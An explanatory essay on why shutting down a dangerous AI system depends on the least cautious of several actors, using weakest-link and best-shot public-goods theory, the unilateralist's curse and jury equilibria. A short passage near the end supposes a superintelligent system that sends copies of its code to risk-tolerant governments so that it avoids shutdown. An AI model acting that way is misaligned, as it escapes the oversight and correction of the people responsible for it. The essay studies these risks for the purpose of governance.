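# When the least cautious actor decides whether a dangerous AI system keeps running

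## When one actor can keep an AI system running

If one company owns an AI system and nobody else has anything like it, the company can shut it down on its own. When several parties can each run a system of about the same ability, one party's shutdown doesn't stop the others. Suppose five developers hold comparable systems, and evidence appears that running even one of them carries a serious chance of catastrophe. Four developers switch theirs off. The fifth looks at the same evidence, thinks the others are overreacting, and keeps its system running. The four have given up whatever their systems earned them, and a dangerous system is still running.

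The fifth developer is a *holdout*, an actor that keeps the system running when the others stop. An *actor* is anyone whose decision affects whether the system runs, including developers, states, cloud providers, and holders of a copy of the model. *Shutdown* means that every comparable dangerous system is off, so it has not happened in this example, even though four developers have stopped. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), a critique of OpenAI's policy for managing severe risks from its models, similarly observes that even if OpenAI mitigated every risk from its own systems, other actors might still deploy dangerous capabilities.

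Economists have studied problems with this structure since the early 1980s, mostly for sea walls and alliances. Their terms apply to AI with little change.

### Public goods and how contributions add up

A public good is something that nobody can be kept from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Economists call these properties non-excludability and non-rivalry. A stable climate has both. Ocean fish stocks lack the second, because a fish that one fleet catches is gone for the rest, and a satellite network lacks the first, because its operator can shut out people who don't pay. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that the safety of advanced AI might also be a public good. No country could be shut out of the benefit of avoiding an AI catastrophe, and one country's benefit wouldn't reduce another's. The researchers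 also expect companies to underinvest in safety, since a company pays the full cost of its safety measures and captures only part of the benefit.

Economists long assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. He distinguished three *aggregation rules*, which are rules that turn separate decisions into one shared outcome.

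Under the *summation rule*, the outcome is the sum of everyone's contributions. Econ Focus' *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015), a short explanation of Hirshleifer's categories from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, gives the example of greenhouse gases, where each country's cuts help a little but aren't enough if the others keep polluting.

Under the *weakest-link rule*, the outcome equals the smallest contribution. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* retells Hirshleifer's example of Anarchia, a low-lying island whose inhabitants each build a dyke along their own stretch of coast. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everybody, so any height an owner builds above that level is wasted. Later economists added the examples of a convoy that sails at the speed of its slowest ship and a chain bridge for which each member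 of the community looks after one link.

Under the *best-shot rule*, the outcome equals the largest contribution. Econ Focus gives the example of asteroid defence, where one successful interception protects the whole planet and a second adds nothing.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a city's walls to show how one structure can fall under any of the three formulas. The city's safety depends on the sum of the builders' efforts if the overall strength of a single wall matters, on the minimum effort if attackers will come over the lowest point, and on the maximum effort if there are several walls and only the highest matters. The table applies each formula to five actors, four of whom contribute one unit each and one of whom contributes nothing.

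| Aggregation rule | Formula | Outcome for contributions 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | x₁ + x₂ + … + x₅ | 4 |
| Weakest-link | min(x₁, x₂, …, x₅) | 0 |
| Best-shot | max(x₁, x₂, …, x₅) | 1 |

Real cases can fall between the summation and weakest-link rules. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to his earlier article, gives a formula for such cases. It is a weighted sum in which each contribution's weight depends on its rank from smallest to largest. If every weight is one, the result is the summation rule. If the smallest contribution has a weight of one and the others zero, it is the weakest-link rule. Putting the whole weight on the largest contribution gives the best-shot rule. Between the summation and weakest-link rules, the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count.

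### Running and shutdown are the same fact

Each of the five developers has a value r, which is 1 if it keeps its system running and 0 if it stops. A dangerous system is running somewhere if at least one of the five values is 1, so the outcome is max(r₁, …, r₅). Running follows the best-shot rule, since one contributor is enough.

Now count contributions to shutdown instead. Write s = 1 for a developer that stops and s = 0 for one that doesn't, so that s is always 1 − r. Shutdown happens only if all five values are 1, so the outcome is min(s₁, …, s₅). Shutdown follows the weakest-link rule. The two descriptions cannot come apart, because

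min(1 − r₁, …, 1 − r₅) = 1 − max(r₁, …, r₅).

The left side represents shutdown, and the right side represents the absence of any running system. If four developers have stopped and one is still running, the maximum of the r values is 1 and the minimum of the s values is 0. Both lines then mean that the danger persists.

The same actor is also *decisive* on either description, meaning that its choice changes the outcome, given what the others do. Once four have stopped, the fifth can end the danger by stopping or prolong it by running, while any of the four could restart or stay off without changing whether a dangerous system is running. With two holdouts, neither is decisive, because if one stopped, the other would still be running. But if the evidence of danger grew month by month, the developers would drop out one after another as it reached the level at which each was willing to stop.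 The last to drop out, the least cautious, would determine when shutdown happens.

Varian reaches a matching result for effort of any size. Under the weakest-link rule, the best level of reliability that the parties will reach on their own is the one preferred by whoever has the lowest benefit relative to cost, and under the best-shot rule the party with the highest ratio does the work. For AI, the developer with the least to gain from shutdown relative to what it costs is also the developer with the most to gain from running. (Under the weakest-link rule the parties can also get stuck at a worse level than the best one, which makes their expectations of one another important.)

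Economists have put both rules into a single model. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016) consider firms that hide a price-fixing agreement from antitrust authorities. The firms follow the weakest-link rule, because the firm that hides the agreement worst exposes them all, and the authorities follow the best-shot rule. The model has two opposing groups, whereas the shutdown case has only one, in which each member's single decision counts towards either running or shutdown.

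In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty technologically advanced nations, each able to cool the planet by spraying sulfate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, lowering the temperature for everyone. The *unilateralist's curse* is the tendency for harmful actions to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning actors can act alone, because the most optimistic actor decides. The more actors there are, the likelier it is that one of them is badly wrong.

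Bostrom and colleagues then consider the reverse case. In a Norse myth, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if every object in the world, living or dead, weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so Baldr stays in the underworld. She is a *spoiler*, an actor that can block alone something that needs everyone's cooperation. A permanent member of the UN Security Council that vetoes a resolution is another. Bostrom and colleagues call such cases formally equivalent to the original, "with merely the sign reversed". The fifth developer fits both cases, because it runs a dangerous system alone and, by doing so, blocks a shutdown that needed all five.

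### When the description fits

The description applies only when several actors can each run a system without the others' help. They may be developers with equally capable systems, or holders of the same model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so a developer that publishes its weights or has them stolen can no longer ensure that the model stops running by switching off its own machines.

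When several parties must jointly keep a single system running, the *most* cautious party decides. Suppose a system needs its developer's engineers, a cloud provider's machines and a utility's electricity. If any of the three withdraws, the system stops, so running follows the weakest-link rule and shutdown follows the best-shot rule. Real cases can combine this arrangement with the one in which the least cautious actor decides. For example, five developers might each need a cloud provider. A dangerous system then runs if at least one developer and its provider are both willing. If all five rent from the same provider, that provider can bring about shutdown alone. Who decides therefore depends not only on the number of developers but also on which other parties each system needs and whether the systems share them.

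A second condition is that one running system must be about as dangerous as five. The weakest-link rule describes shutdown exactly, but it describes safety only to the extent that this condition holds. Suppose, for illustration, that each running system has a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, five systems together carry a chance of about 9.6%, which falls to 2% when four developers stop. Those four have not achieved shutdown, but they have removed most of the risk, so the summation rule better describes what they accomplished. If instead all five systems share one flaw that would show itself in any of them, the chance is near 2% whether one runs or five, and the four have gained almost nothing. The aggregation rules can't determine which case is closer to the truth, because that depends on how AI systems fail.

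Third, the harm has to reach everybody. Brooks argues that this condition can fail even on Anarchia, because a worried owner could build a dyke around all of his own land, including the side that faces his neighbour. If two owners split a square island, each would need a dyke three times as long as one side of the island, instead of twice as long if they cooperated. The dyke would cost half as much again, but it would keep the owner dry whatever his neighbour did, so flood protection would no longer be a weakest-link good. Similarly, a country might be able to protect itself from a dangerous AI system running elsewhere. That is plausible for some harms, such as bad decisions by a model inside one company. It is hard to imagine for the harms that prompt talk of shutdown, such as an engineered pandemic or a system that escapes human control.

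### Why some actors are less cautious than others

An actor keeps its system running if it estimates that the chance of catastrophe is no higher than its *risk tolerance*, the highest chance at which it would still run the system. Two actors can therefore decide differently because their estimates differ or because their risk tolerances do. If both estimate a 5% chance and only one keeps its system running, their risk tolerances must differ.

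Developers may estimate the danger differently. If two developers would each accept up to a 10% risk of catastrophe, one that estimates the risk at 5% keeps going, and one that estimates it at 20% stops. Agents differ only in this way in the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, where they all want the common good but "simply disagree" about what serves it. No one needs to be biased, because honest errors in both directions are enough to produce the disagreement.

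They may have different attitudes to risk. Both developers now estimate the risk at 5%, and both stand to gain and lose the same things, but one will accept a risk of up to 10%, while the other gives more weight to the worst outcome and won't go above 2%. Sharing their evidence won't change either decision, because they already agree on the odds.

Actors may also tolerate different levels of risk because they gain and lose different amounts. Suppose an actor gains G if it runs the system and nothing goes wrong, loses L in a catastrophe, and runs the system whenever its expected gain exceeds its expected loss. If p is the chance of catastrophe, it runs the system when (1 − p) × G > p × L, or p < G / (G + L). A developer whose loss would be 99 times its gain tolerates a risk of up to 1%, so it stops if it estimates the risk at 5%. A second developer faces the same loss but is close to bankruptcy,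 and staying in business makes its gain eleven times as large. It tolerates a risk of up to 11 / (11 + 99), or 10%, so it keeps the system running at the same 5% estimate, even though it is no more reckless by temperament. States can differ in the same way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, describes how countries benefit when others restrict dangerous capabilities but prefer to keep their own advantages in development.

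An outside observer can't easily tell whether a holdout differs from the others in its estimate, its stakes or its attitude to risk. Brooks describes an islander who will pay for a taller dyke as more nervous or perhaps a worse sailor, and the dyke ends up the same height either way. Bostrom and colleagues say much the same of Security Council vetoes, some of which presumably reflect national interests and others an honest judgement about the common good. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to change the holdout's mind, because new evidence can change an estimate and a subsidy or fine can change the stakes, but neither does much to change an attitude to risk.

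The holdout may also be right. If the evidence was misleading and the systems are safe, the four developers who stopped have given up something valuable and the fifth has kept it. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, letting agents act alone does not hurt good initiatives, because even if some agents are too timid, another will probably go ahead. The least cautious actor's power over shutdown does harm only when the system is dangerous enough that stopping it would be better.

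Lone actors have a mixed historical record. Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm, and they became the country's most reviled pest. In a more favorable case, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret documents that exposed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. The people with clearance to read them would presumably have voted to keep them secret. Bostrom and colleagues concede that lone action may well have done more good than harm over the centuries, though they suspect that people remember its successes better than its failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online post, uses that concession to argue that the curse is mostly beneficial.

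Even if the post is right about history, it is weak support for a developer that keeps running a dangerous AI system after others have stopped. An average over leaks, inventions and scientific heresies consists mainly of cases in which a mistake was survivable. Four developers who stop for no good reason lose time and money but can start again, whereas a fifth that is wrong to continue may have no later chance to correct the error.

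## The view that more actors and wider disagreement make shutdown less likely

One actor who mistakenly refuses to shut the system down is enough to keep it running. On this view, a group is more likely to include such an actor when it has more members and when their judgements differ more widely.

### The model

Bostrom and colleagues put the unilateralist's curse into a small mathematical model. Let the initiative that any one actor can take alone be keeping a dangerous AI system running. It has a true value, V*, which takes in all the good and bad that would follow for everybody. If V* is below zero, the system ought to be off. None of the N actors knows V*. Each forms an estimate, which equals V* plus a random error d. The errors are independent, so one actor's mistake reveals nothing about another's. An actor keeps the system running if its own estimate is above zero, and otherwise it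 stops. (Actors who knew about the curse could demand a higher estimate before carrying on, which would change the result.)

Suppose V* is −1. An actor whose error is +0.4 estimates the value at −0.6 and stops. An actor whose error is +1.3 estimates it at +0.3 and carries on. In general, an actor carries on by mistake when its error is larger than −V*, which here is 1. Write F(x) for the chance that an error is x or smaller. Each actor then has a chance F(−V*) of correctly stopping. Because the errors are independent, the chance that all N stop is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times, and the chance that at least one wrongly carries on is

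1 − F(−V*)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues use errors that follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so overestimates are as common as underestimates. With V* at −1, a single actor carries on by mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is almost exactly 50% with four actors, 58% with five and 97% with twenty.

The *spread* is the standard deviation, across actors, of the value they place on keeping the system running. It is 1 in those figures, and the table repeats the calculation for spreads of 0.5 and 2. Each cell is the chance that at least one actor keeps the system running when V* is −1.

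| Number of actors | Spread 0.5 | Spread 1 | Spread 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 16% | 31% |
| 2 | 4% | 29% | 52% |
| 4 | 9% | 50% | 77% |
| 5 | 11% | 58% | 84% |
| 10 | 21% | 82% | 98% |
| 20 | 37% | 97% | over 99.9% |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the value of running an AI system on this scale, and the choice of −1 is arbitrary. Only the ratio between V* and the spread affects the result, so a true value of −2 with a spread of 2 gives the same percentages as −1 with a spread of 1. In the middle column, a typical error is roughly as large as the harm.

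The opposite mistake, shutting down a system worth running, is much rarer. If V* is +1, the system is shut down only if all five actors underestimate it badly enough to stop, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the same work, gives the expected payoff as V* × (1 − F(−V*)^N). For five actors, that is almost the full +1 when V* is +1. When V* is −1, it is about −0.58, so the group suffers more than half of the possible harm on average.

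Shutdown reverses the problem of one actor being able to take an action alone, because it succeeds only if every actor stops. In the story of Baldr, one refusal to weep was likewise enough to keep him in Hel. If the true value of keeping the system running (V*) is −1, each of five actors has an 84% chance of correctly stopping, and the chance that all five stop is 42%.

A shutdown also has to last. Suppose the five actors reconsider once a year and their errors are independent each time. The chance that all five are still shut down after three decisions is 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42, or about 7%, the same as the chance that fifteen actors deciding once would all shut down. The assumption of independent errors is pessimistic, since a developer that judged last year's evidence soberly will probably judge this year's soberly too. But actors will face the decision more than once, because one that has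 stopped can always start again.

As the number of actors, N, grows, the chance that at least one wrongly continues approaches 1. Bostrom and colleagues prove this in their working paper and note one exception. If errors have an upper limit, and V*, the true value of continuing, is so far below zero that even the largest possible error can't make it look positive, the chance stays at zero however many actors there are. The curse would therefore not apply to a danger so obvious that nobody could miss it, and much of the disagreement about AI shutdown is about whether the danger will ever be that obvious.

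The history of the hydrogen bomb shows how one more actor can undo the restraint of the others. Until the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had decided to keep the mechanism secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then worked it out themselves and published it, because they believed that nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War by keeping policy in the hands of a security elite. Bostrom and colleagues, who describe the case, think it may be too soon to say whether publication did more harm than good.

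### Why the deciding judgement tends to be too favourable

A similar problem occurs in auctions. Bidders' estimates of an item's worth differ, and the bidder with the highest estimate wins. If the estimates are right on average, the winner has probably overpaid, which economists call the *winner's curse*. Armstrong (2016) starts from the same point in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues, noting that everyone else at the auction, and perhaps everyone else in the world with an interest in the item, thought it was worth less than the winner paid.

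Suppose a painting is worth £100,000 to anyone who buys it, and bidders' estimates have a standard deviation of £10,000. The highest estimate averages about £112,000 with five bidders and about £119,000 with twenty. Each bidder is as accurate as before, but the larger auction is more likely to include a large overestimate, and the bidder who makes it wins.

An actor that keeps an AI system running is in the position of the winning bidder in an auction. But the actors in the model want what is best for everyone rather than a bargain for themselves. If the most optimistic of them is mistaken, everyone bears the loss, whereas a bidder bears its own.

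The model seems to contradict the idea that larger groups are wiser. Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, holds that if each member of a group is more likely than not to be right, and the members err independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. The theorem still holds if members are right more than half the time only on average, or if there is some correlation between their votes.

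The model and the theorem are compatible because they use different rules for turning judgements into an outcome. Suppose the five actors, with V* at −1 and a spread of 1, decide by majority. The decision is wrong only if at least three of them make the same mistake, which happens about 3% of the time. With nine actors the figure falls to 0.7%. If instead any one of them can continue alone, the chance of a wrong decision is 58% with five actors and 79% with nine. A majority vote follows the middle of the group, where errors cancel out. Whether an AI system keeps running depends on the most favourable judgement, which tends to be further from the truth when there are more actors.

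### Spread and the number of actors

How far it drifts is a standard question in statistics. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an exact formula for the average value of any ranked member of a sample. For the highest of N judgements, measured in standard deviations above the mean, the formula becomes

E(N) = N × ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx,

where φ is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ is the share of the curve that lies below x. One judgement has to land at x, the other N − 1 have to land below it, and any of the N could be the one on top.

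Solving the integral gives 0.56 standard deviations for two actors, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty, so each additional actor adds less than the one before. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation (0.2069 × ln(ln N) + 0.942)^4, which is accurate for two to a hundred million draws. Because it depends on the logarithm of a logarithm, it grows very slowly, from about 2.5 standard deviations for a hundred actors to about 4.9 for a million.

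The average highest judgement exceeds the true value by the spread multiplied by E(N), so doubling the spread doubles the gap. Going from five actors to twenty raises E(N) from 1.16 to 1.87, which widens the gap as much as increasing the spread by about 60% among the original five. Doubling the gap by adding actors alone would mean going from five actors to about sixty.

Disagreement looks more important than the number of actors only by this measure. Whether shutdown happens depends on whether any judgement ends up above zero, and using the chance of that as the measure can reverse the ranking. With V* at −1, widening the spread by 60% among five actors raises the chance of a holdout from 58% to 79%. Keeping the original spread but increasing the number of actors to twenty raises it to 97%. No amount of disagreement among five actors can push the chance above 97%, because each of them still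 stops at least half the time.

The ranking changes when the danger is greater. If V* is −3 and the spread is 1, the chance of a holdout is 0.7% with five actors and 2.7% with twenty. With five actors, doubling the spread raises the chance to 29%. Spread matters most when continuing would be a serious mistake, because only an extreme error can produce a holdout and a wider bell curve makes extreme errors far more common. In close cases the number of actors matters most, because a modest error is enough and each additional actor has a fair chance of making one.

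If all actors value the system equally, their number does not affect whether it is shut down. Whether there is one actor or twenty, the system stops if they all value it at −1 and keeps running if they all value it at +1. The number of AI developers is therefore of little use for estimating the chance of shutdown without some idea of how much their judgements differ.

Wider disagreement can also make shutdown more likely if the average actor wants to continue, though it doesn't help much with more than a few actors. The table assumes that the average actor wants to stop. Suppose instead that the average actor places a value of +1 on running the system. Shutdown then requires every actor to value running it below zero. When the spread rises from 1 to 2, the chance of shutdown rises from 16% to 31% with one actor, from 2.5% to 9.5% with two, and from about 0.01% to 0.3% with five. With five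 actors it can never pass 1 in 32, however wide the spread. If the average is exactly zero, spread makes no difference, and each extra actor halves the chance of shutdown.

### Judgements that move together

The figures so far assume that AI developers' errors are independent, which is unlikely. Their researchers read the same papers, move between the same companies and run many of the same tests. If a popular test misses a dangerous ability, the developers who rely on it will all underestimate the danger.

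A simple way to model correlated errors is to split each error into a part that all actors share and a part of their own. If the correlation between any two actors' errors is ρ, the shared part makes up a fraction ρ of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). The shared part moves all the judgements up or down together, so only the individual parts separate them. The individual part has a standard deviation √(1 − ρ) times that of the whole error, and the gap between the average judgement and the most favourable one shrinks by the same factor. For five actors, the gap falls from 1.16 to 0.82 at a correlation of 0.5, and to half its original size at 0.75.

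The chance of a wrong continuation falls too. With V* at −1 and a total standard deviation of 1, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 lowers the chance from 58% to about 41% for five actors and from 97% to about 65% for twenty. At a correlation of 1, the group behaves as a single actor and the chance is 16% whatever its size. The curse is weaker at a correlation of 0.5 but still large. The 97% figure assumes a degree of independence that a real industry almost certainly lacks.

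Correlated error creates its own risk, because if the shared part leads everyone to badly underrate the danger, everyone continues. A lasting bias in one direction is a related problem. Bostrom and colleagues treat optimism bias as separate from the curse, since with enough of it even a lone actor would often go ahead with something harmful. They also consider actors who habitually overrate danger, for whom the curse might do some good by offsetting their timidity. But this excess caution gives less protection as the number of actors grows. If every actor underrates the value of running by a full unit, at least one still keeps the system running 11% of the time with five actors and 37% of the time with twenty.

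### Error and attitude

In the original model, actors differ only because they make mistakes, but real actors also differ in risk tolerance. Both mistaken estimates (*error*) and differences in risk tolerance (*attitude*) widen the disagreement between actors.

The 2013 paper touches on this in a note about agents who pursue their own interest instead of the common good. Such agents can harm the group without making an error, if their interest differs from everyone else's, or by overestimating what they would gain.

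Information removes error but does not change attitudes. Suppose again that V* is −1 and the total spread is 1, where V* is now the value that the average actor would place on running the system if it knew all the facts. Suppose also that error and attitude each supply half the variance. If every actor learned the full truth, the spread would fall to the square root of one half, or about 0.71, and the chance of a holdout among five actors would drop from 58% to about 34%. The same information would remove the risk altogether if error supplied all the variance, and would leave the chance at 58% if attitude supplied all of it.

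Five actors who pool all their evidence arrive at the average of their estimates, which still contains some error that they now all share. In the half-and-half case, that leaves the chance of a holdout at about 37%. This is just slightly above 34%, so pooling achieves most of the possible reduction even with only a few actors.

Actors may not share their evidence. Bostrom and colleagues point out that communication takes time and money, that actors may not know who the others are, and that the information itself is sometimes dangerous. This last problem applies to evidence about AI. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work on making systems safe also tends to make them more powerful, or needs powerful systems to carry it out. A developer that tells others exactly why its system is dangerous may also be telling them how to build one, in which case sharing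 would reduce disagreement but increase the number of actors.

Full sharing doesn't guarantee agreement about the facts, either. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfectly rational people who start from the same beliefs, and who know one another's conclusions, cannot disagree. Developers and governments don't start from the same beliefs about what an untested AI system is likely to do. Some differences that look like error may therefore remain after all data is shared, and have the same practical effect as differences in attitude.

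### The view applied to AI

Blomquist and colleagues treat different parts of AI safety as public goods with different aggregation rules. Common safety standards need the combined efforts of many parties, as the regulation of ozone-depleting chemicals did. A breakthrough in proving mathematically that software behaves as intended would be a best-shot good, because one team could find it and everybody could use it. They class unsafe development as a weakest-link problem, because unsafe work in any one place could endanger everybody, much as a disease can spread from one country to others. They therefore suggest basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction where companies develop or deploy AI.

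Their classification is qualitative. It covers safety in general, of which shutdown is a special case, and the sixteen co-authors warn that none of them necessarily agrees with every point. They raise one difficulty that the mathematical model leaves out, which is that companies can move to places with lighter rules, known as regulatory flight. In the model, errors fall at random across a fixed set of actors. If companies can choose where to work, the most permissive jurisdiction attracts those that most want permission, and it attracts more of them as other jurisdictions tighten their rules.

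In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue against a race between the United States and China to build AI that surpasses humans at most cognitive tasks, warning that it could become a race to the bottom on safety. Several of their observations suggest that actors will make large errors about the danger. Tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often inaccurate, and it is hard to tell how AI affects the balance of power between states. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers put the chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043 at 50% or more, and the rest put it lower. Experts who disagree that much about the danger will probably also disagree about when to stop.

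Actors can also misjudge a rival's intentions. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took to start the reaction, so a bomb of unprecedented power might be possible. He decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that the Germans were probably working on the same thing, confided in colleagues and set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. His decision to speak had rested on that estimate, not on any new physics. An AI developer that believes a less careful competitor is close behind might reason the same way. The model doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that an initiative has the same value whoever carries it out, whereas developers often think the world is better off if they get there first.

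The number of actors can also grow. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the spread of powerful AI among the factors that make catastrophe more likely, partly because it lets more groups do advanced AI development, which makes a coordinated pause harder. Even systems that are harmless in themselves have this effect if they can help with AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the same point about hardware in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When they wrote it, training a leading model took more than 100,000 specialised chips, which cost roughly $30,000 each and together draw as much power as a small city. Few organisations can assemble that many, and satellites can find those that do. But better algorithms reduce the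 number of chips needed, and running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect shutdown to become harder with every month of delay.

An AI system might even recruit new actors itself. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who imagines a superintelligent system that sends copies of its code, with instructions, to governments that have little to lose and much to gain. These governments tolerate the most risk. Actors recruited this way wouldn't be random draws from the same bell curve. Each would be more likely to hold out than the last, so the table would understate how much adding actors reduces the chance of shutdown.

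Yudkowsky and Soares hold the most extreme form of this view. In their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with something like today's methods, every human being will die. This follows the best-shot rule, since a single builder is enough to decide the outcome for everyone. They conclude that only a worldwide ban would prevent it. In a *New York Times* interview reported in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn*, Yudkowsky said that he would count the book a success if it helped to bring about a treaty shutting AI down, and that anything less would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". The remark fits the weakest-link rule, under which four shutdowns out of five achieve nothing. In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Why not use international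 cooperation to build AI safely*, they write that even a single joint international project would need a ban everywhere else, since otherwise its members wouldn't have enough time.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more hopeful about holdouts than this might suggest, because it treats the disagreement as mostly error. It describes a national leader who believes that AI has a 95% chance of bringing great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. It accepts that some state might be reckless enough to take that bet, but it argues that those odds are badly wrong and that leaders who understood the real odds would want a ban for the sake of their own lives.

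Differences in risk tolerance affect the decision only when the danger lies between what cautious and bold actors will accept. At a 5% chance of catastrophe, an actor that tolerates a 2% risk stops, while one that tolerates 10% continues. At a 95% chance both stop, as does anyone who doesn't value the gain from continuing at more than nineteen times the loss from catastrophe. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the odds, better information would show that the danger is well above the range where actors disagree, and very few would want to keep their systems running.

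But if the evidence supports a risk closer to 5%, or never becomes clear enough to settle the matter, people can still misjudge the risk and still differ in how much of it they accept. No briefing will then change the choice made by the leader in Yudkowsky and Soares's example. They report that some prominent researchers and technology executives have already called the destruction of humanity acceptable for the sake of progress. Someone with that view hardly counts extinction as a loss, and so would tolerate a risk close to 100%. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on persuasion alone. They would have the states that sign a treaty monitor compliance and, as a last resort, use force.

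The model also assumes that each actor decides independently, an assumption that needs care when the model is applied to states or large companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, agree that most of the risks of a race are present even when only one's rival is racing, which is another form of the weakest-link rule, but they add that a country's own conduct influences how likely its rival is to race. If one actor's restraint makes another less afraid of falling behind, the chance that all of them stop could be well above the product of their separate chances. Restraint can also make a rival more likely to race, if the rival sees it as an opportunity to pull ahead.

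## The view that actors who reason about the rule correct for it

In the model of the unilateralist's curse, each actor takes its own estimate of the net benefit at face value and keeps its system running whenever that estimate is above zero. An actor that understood how the outcome comes about would be more careful, because its decision matters only if all the others stop. In that case, the others probably judged the danger to be greater than it did, so its own estimate is probably too optimistic. On this view, actors who reason this way can undo much of the curse without talking to one another.

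### Why following one's own estimate is not an equilibrium

The argument comes from work on juries. A jury that must be unanimous to convict resembles a group of AI developers who must all stop for a shutdown to happen. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, modelled jurors who consider when their votes would affect the verdict. An online post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, applies their model to scientists deciding whether to publish a risky paper, and the model also applies to AI shutdown.

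Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each actor runs its own tests and gets a favourable or an unfavourable result, which is right 75% of the time. The actors all want to run the system if it is safe and stop it if it is dangerous, and they consider the two mistakes equally bad. A lone actor with a favourable result should continue, because there is a 75% chance that the system is safe.

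Suppose there are five actors, each planning to follow its own result, and one of them gets a favourable result. Its choice makes a difference only if the other four all stop, which means they all got unfavourable results. The odds of safety start at 1 to 1. The favourable result multiplies them by 3, and each unfavourable result divides them by 3, which leaves 3 to 81. The chance that the system is safe is then 1 in 28, or less than 4%, so the actor should stop. It can work this out before it knows what anyone else found.

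If the results are right with probability p, the chance of safety for a decisive actor with a favourable result is

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^(N − 2)),

which for fifteen actors is about 1 in 1.6 million. With three or more actors, then, following one's own result is not a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no actor can gain by departing alone. If everyone else follows their own results, each actor does better by stopping.

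Sensible bidders at an auction reason in the same way. In the earlier example, the highest of five estimates of a £100,000 painting averaged about £112,000. A bidder who knows this takes roughly £12,000 off its own estimate, because if it wins, its estimate is likely to be too high by about that much. Economists call this *bid shading*.

### A higher threshold for continuing

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much actors should lower their estimates of an initiative's value. They assume that true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and that each actor's estimate contains an independent error with the same standard deviation. Each actor goes ahead only if its estimate exceeds a shared threshold, chosen to maximize the group's expected value.

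An actor who corrects for the rule keeps an AI system running only if its estimate of the value of doing so exceeds a threshold, which is zero for a lone actor, 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. If the true value is −1, raising the threshold from zero to 1 lowers the chance that at least one of four actors continues from 50% to about 9%. The higher threshold also makes them shut down more systems worth running. If the true value is +1, all four stop about 6% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% at a threshold of zero.

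Bostrom and colleagues find that, with five actors, the best threshold does nearly as well on average as methods that require the actors to communicate. Their calculation assumes that every actor knows how the true values and the errors are distributed, and that the others are using the same threshold.

### The mixed equilibrium

In the model with only two test results, an actor can't raise its threshold slightly. It could always stop instead, but that isn't an equilibrium either. If everyone always stopped, an actor would learn nothing about the others' results from being decisive. An actor with a favourable result would again estimate a 75% chance that the system is safe, and should continue.

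The post finds an equilibrium between these extremes. An actor with an unfavourable result always stops, and an actor with a favourable result continues with some probability x. This is called a *mixed* equilibrium because the actors randomise. An actor will randomise only if continuing and stopping look equally good to it, since otherwise it would choose the better one.

Let q be the lowest chance of safety at which an actor would continue, which is 100% minus its risk tolerance. If the system is safe, any other actor stops with probability 1 − px. If it is dangerous, that probability is 1 − (1 − p)x. A decisive actor with a favourable result is therefore indifferent when

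(p / (1 − p)) × [(1 − px) / (1 − (1 − p)x)]^(N − 1) = q / (1 − q).

The left side is the odds of safety, given the actor's own result and the fact that the N − 1 others have stopped. Solving for x gives

x = (R − 1) / (p(1 + R) − 1), where R = [p(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q)]^(1 / (N − 1)).

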